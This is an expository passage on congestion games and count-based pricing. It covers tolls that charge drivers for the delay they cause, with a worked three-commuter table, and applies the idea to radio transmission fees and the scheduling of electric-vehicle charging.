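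Giving agents different information can shorten journeys. In groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes when all of them saw only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all of them got the warning. The average was 65 minutes when five got the warning and the other 15 saw the travel times. Mixing people with agents also lowered the average, but not equally for everyone. With five people and 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

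### Prices that depend only on counts

A designer can often improve an equilibrium by charging each user for the delay she causes to others. If a road takes t(m) minutes with m users, one more user slows each of the others by t(m) − t(m − 1). The toll, measured in minutes, should therefore be

(m − 1) × [t(m) − t(m − 1)].

To set a toll, the designer needs to know only how many drivers use the road, not who they are. For the original three commuters, only road A needs a toll, because road B always takes 25 minutes.

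| Drivers on A | Toll for each | Time on A plus toll | Total travel time of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 65 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

A second driver would now pay the equivalent of 30 minutes on A, so she prefers B. In every pure equilibrium, exactly one driver takes A, which gives the lowest total travel time. This works in any congestion game where each player uses one facility, because the tolls make the potential equal to the total travel time. A driver who benefits from switching therefore also reduces the total.

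The same toll also puts the right person on road A. If road B feels ten minutes longer to Cleo, the only pure equilibrium has her alone on A, and the designer does not need to know that she dislikes B. If Ana were alone on A instead, Cleo would join her, because 30 minutes is better than the 35 that B feels like to her, and Ana would then leave. But this assumes that a minute of delay is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, the right toll depends on who is on the road as well as how many.

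Radio devices could pay a similar fee for each attempt to transmit. A fee of 0.37 would make the ten devices transmit with the best shared probability, 0.08. They would still gain nothing unless the operator returned the revenue to them, for example in equal shares.

The shape of the price function also matters. *Price-Coordinated Mean Field Games with State Augmentation for Decentralized Battery Charging* (2026) compares a price that rises linearly with average charging and one that levels off at a maximum. In simulations, both reduced the peak in charging. But the linear price rose sharply near the end, when charging changed quickly as the batteries approached their targets, while the price that levels off stayed stable.

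### When it matters who the players are

Location is a common reason anonymity fails. A price based on a region's total demand treats all cars alike, but a transformer may serve fewer than a dozen homes, and a few cars charging together can overload it. Bailey and colleagues argue that hourly prices that follow the wholesale market could make this worse by concentrating charging in even fewer cheap hours. A price that solved the problem would have to vary by household as well as by hour. They expect customers and regulators to resist this, so they favour letting software schedule the cars on each transformer. In *Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks*, Liu, Phanivong and colleagues (2017) leave the decisions to individual cars but add limits on voltage and equipment to the valley-filling problem.

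Engineers can often deal with location on roads by grouping drivers by where they start and where they are going. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine people chose between an expressway and one local road, and six chose between the same expressway and a different local road. A driver does not care who else is on the expressway, but she cannot use the other group's local road. The game therefore has two types of player and is still anonymous within each type.

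Players of unequal size are easier to handle if everyone responds only to a total. A car that charges at 6 kW affects the price as much as two that charge at 3 kW, so the utility can add up kilowatts instead of counting cars. Traffic engineers similarly count a lorry as several cars, which gives the right travel times, although a pure equilibrium may still not exist. A company that controls thousands of cars is a different problem because it can move the price by itself and has a reason to take its effect into account.

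Some users also need priority. In Alberta, owners with managed charging could press a "Charge Now" button if they gave up that day's reward. They used it only 44 times in 5,743 managed sessions, so it hardly affected the schedule. If many users need priority, engineers can treat them as a separate type with its own rules, just as cities give buses their own lanes.
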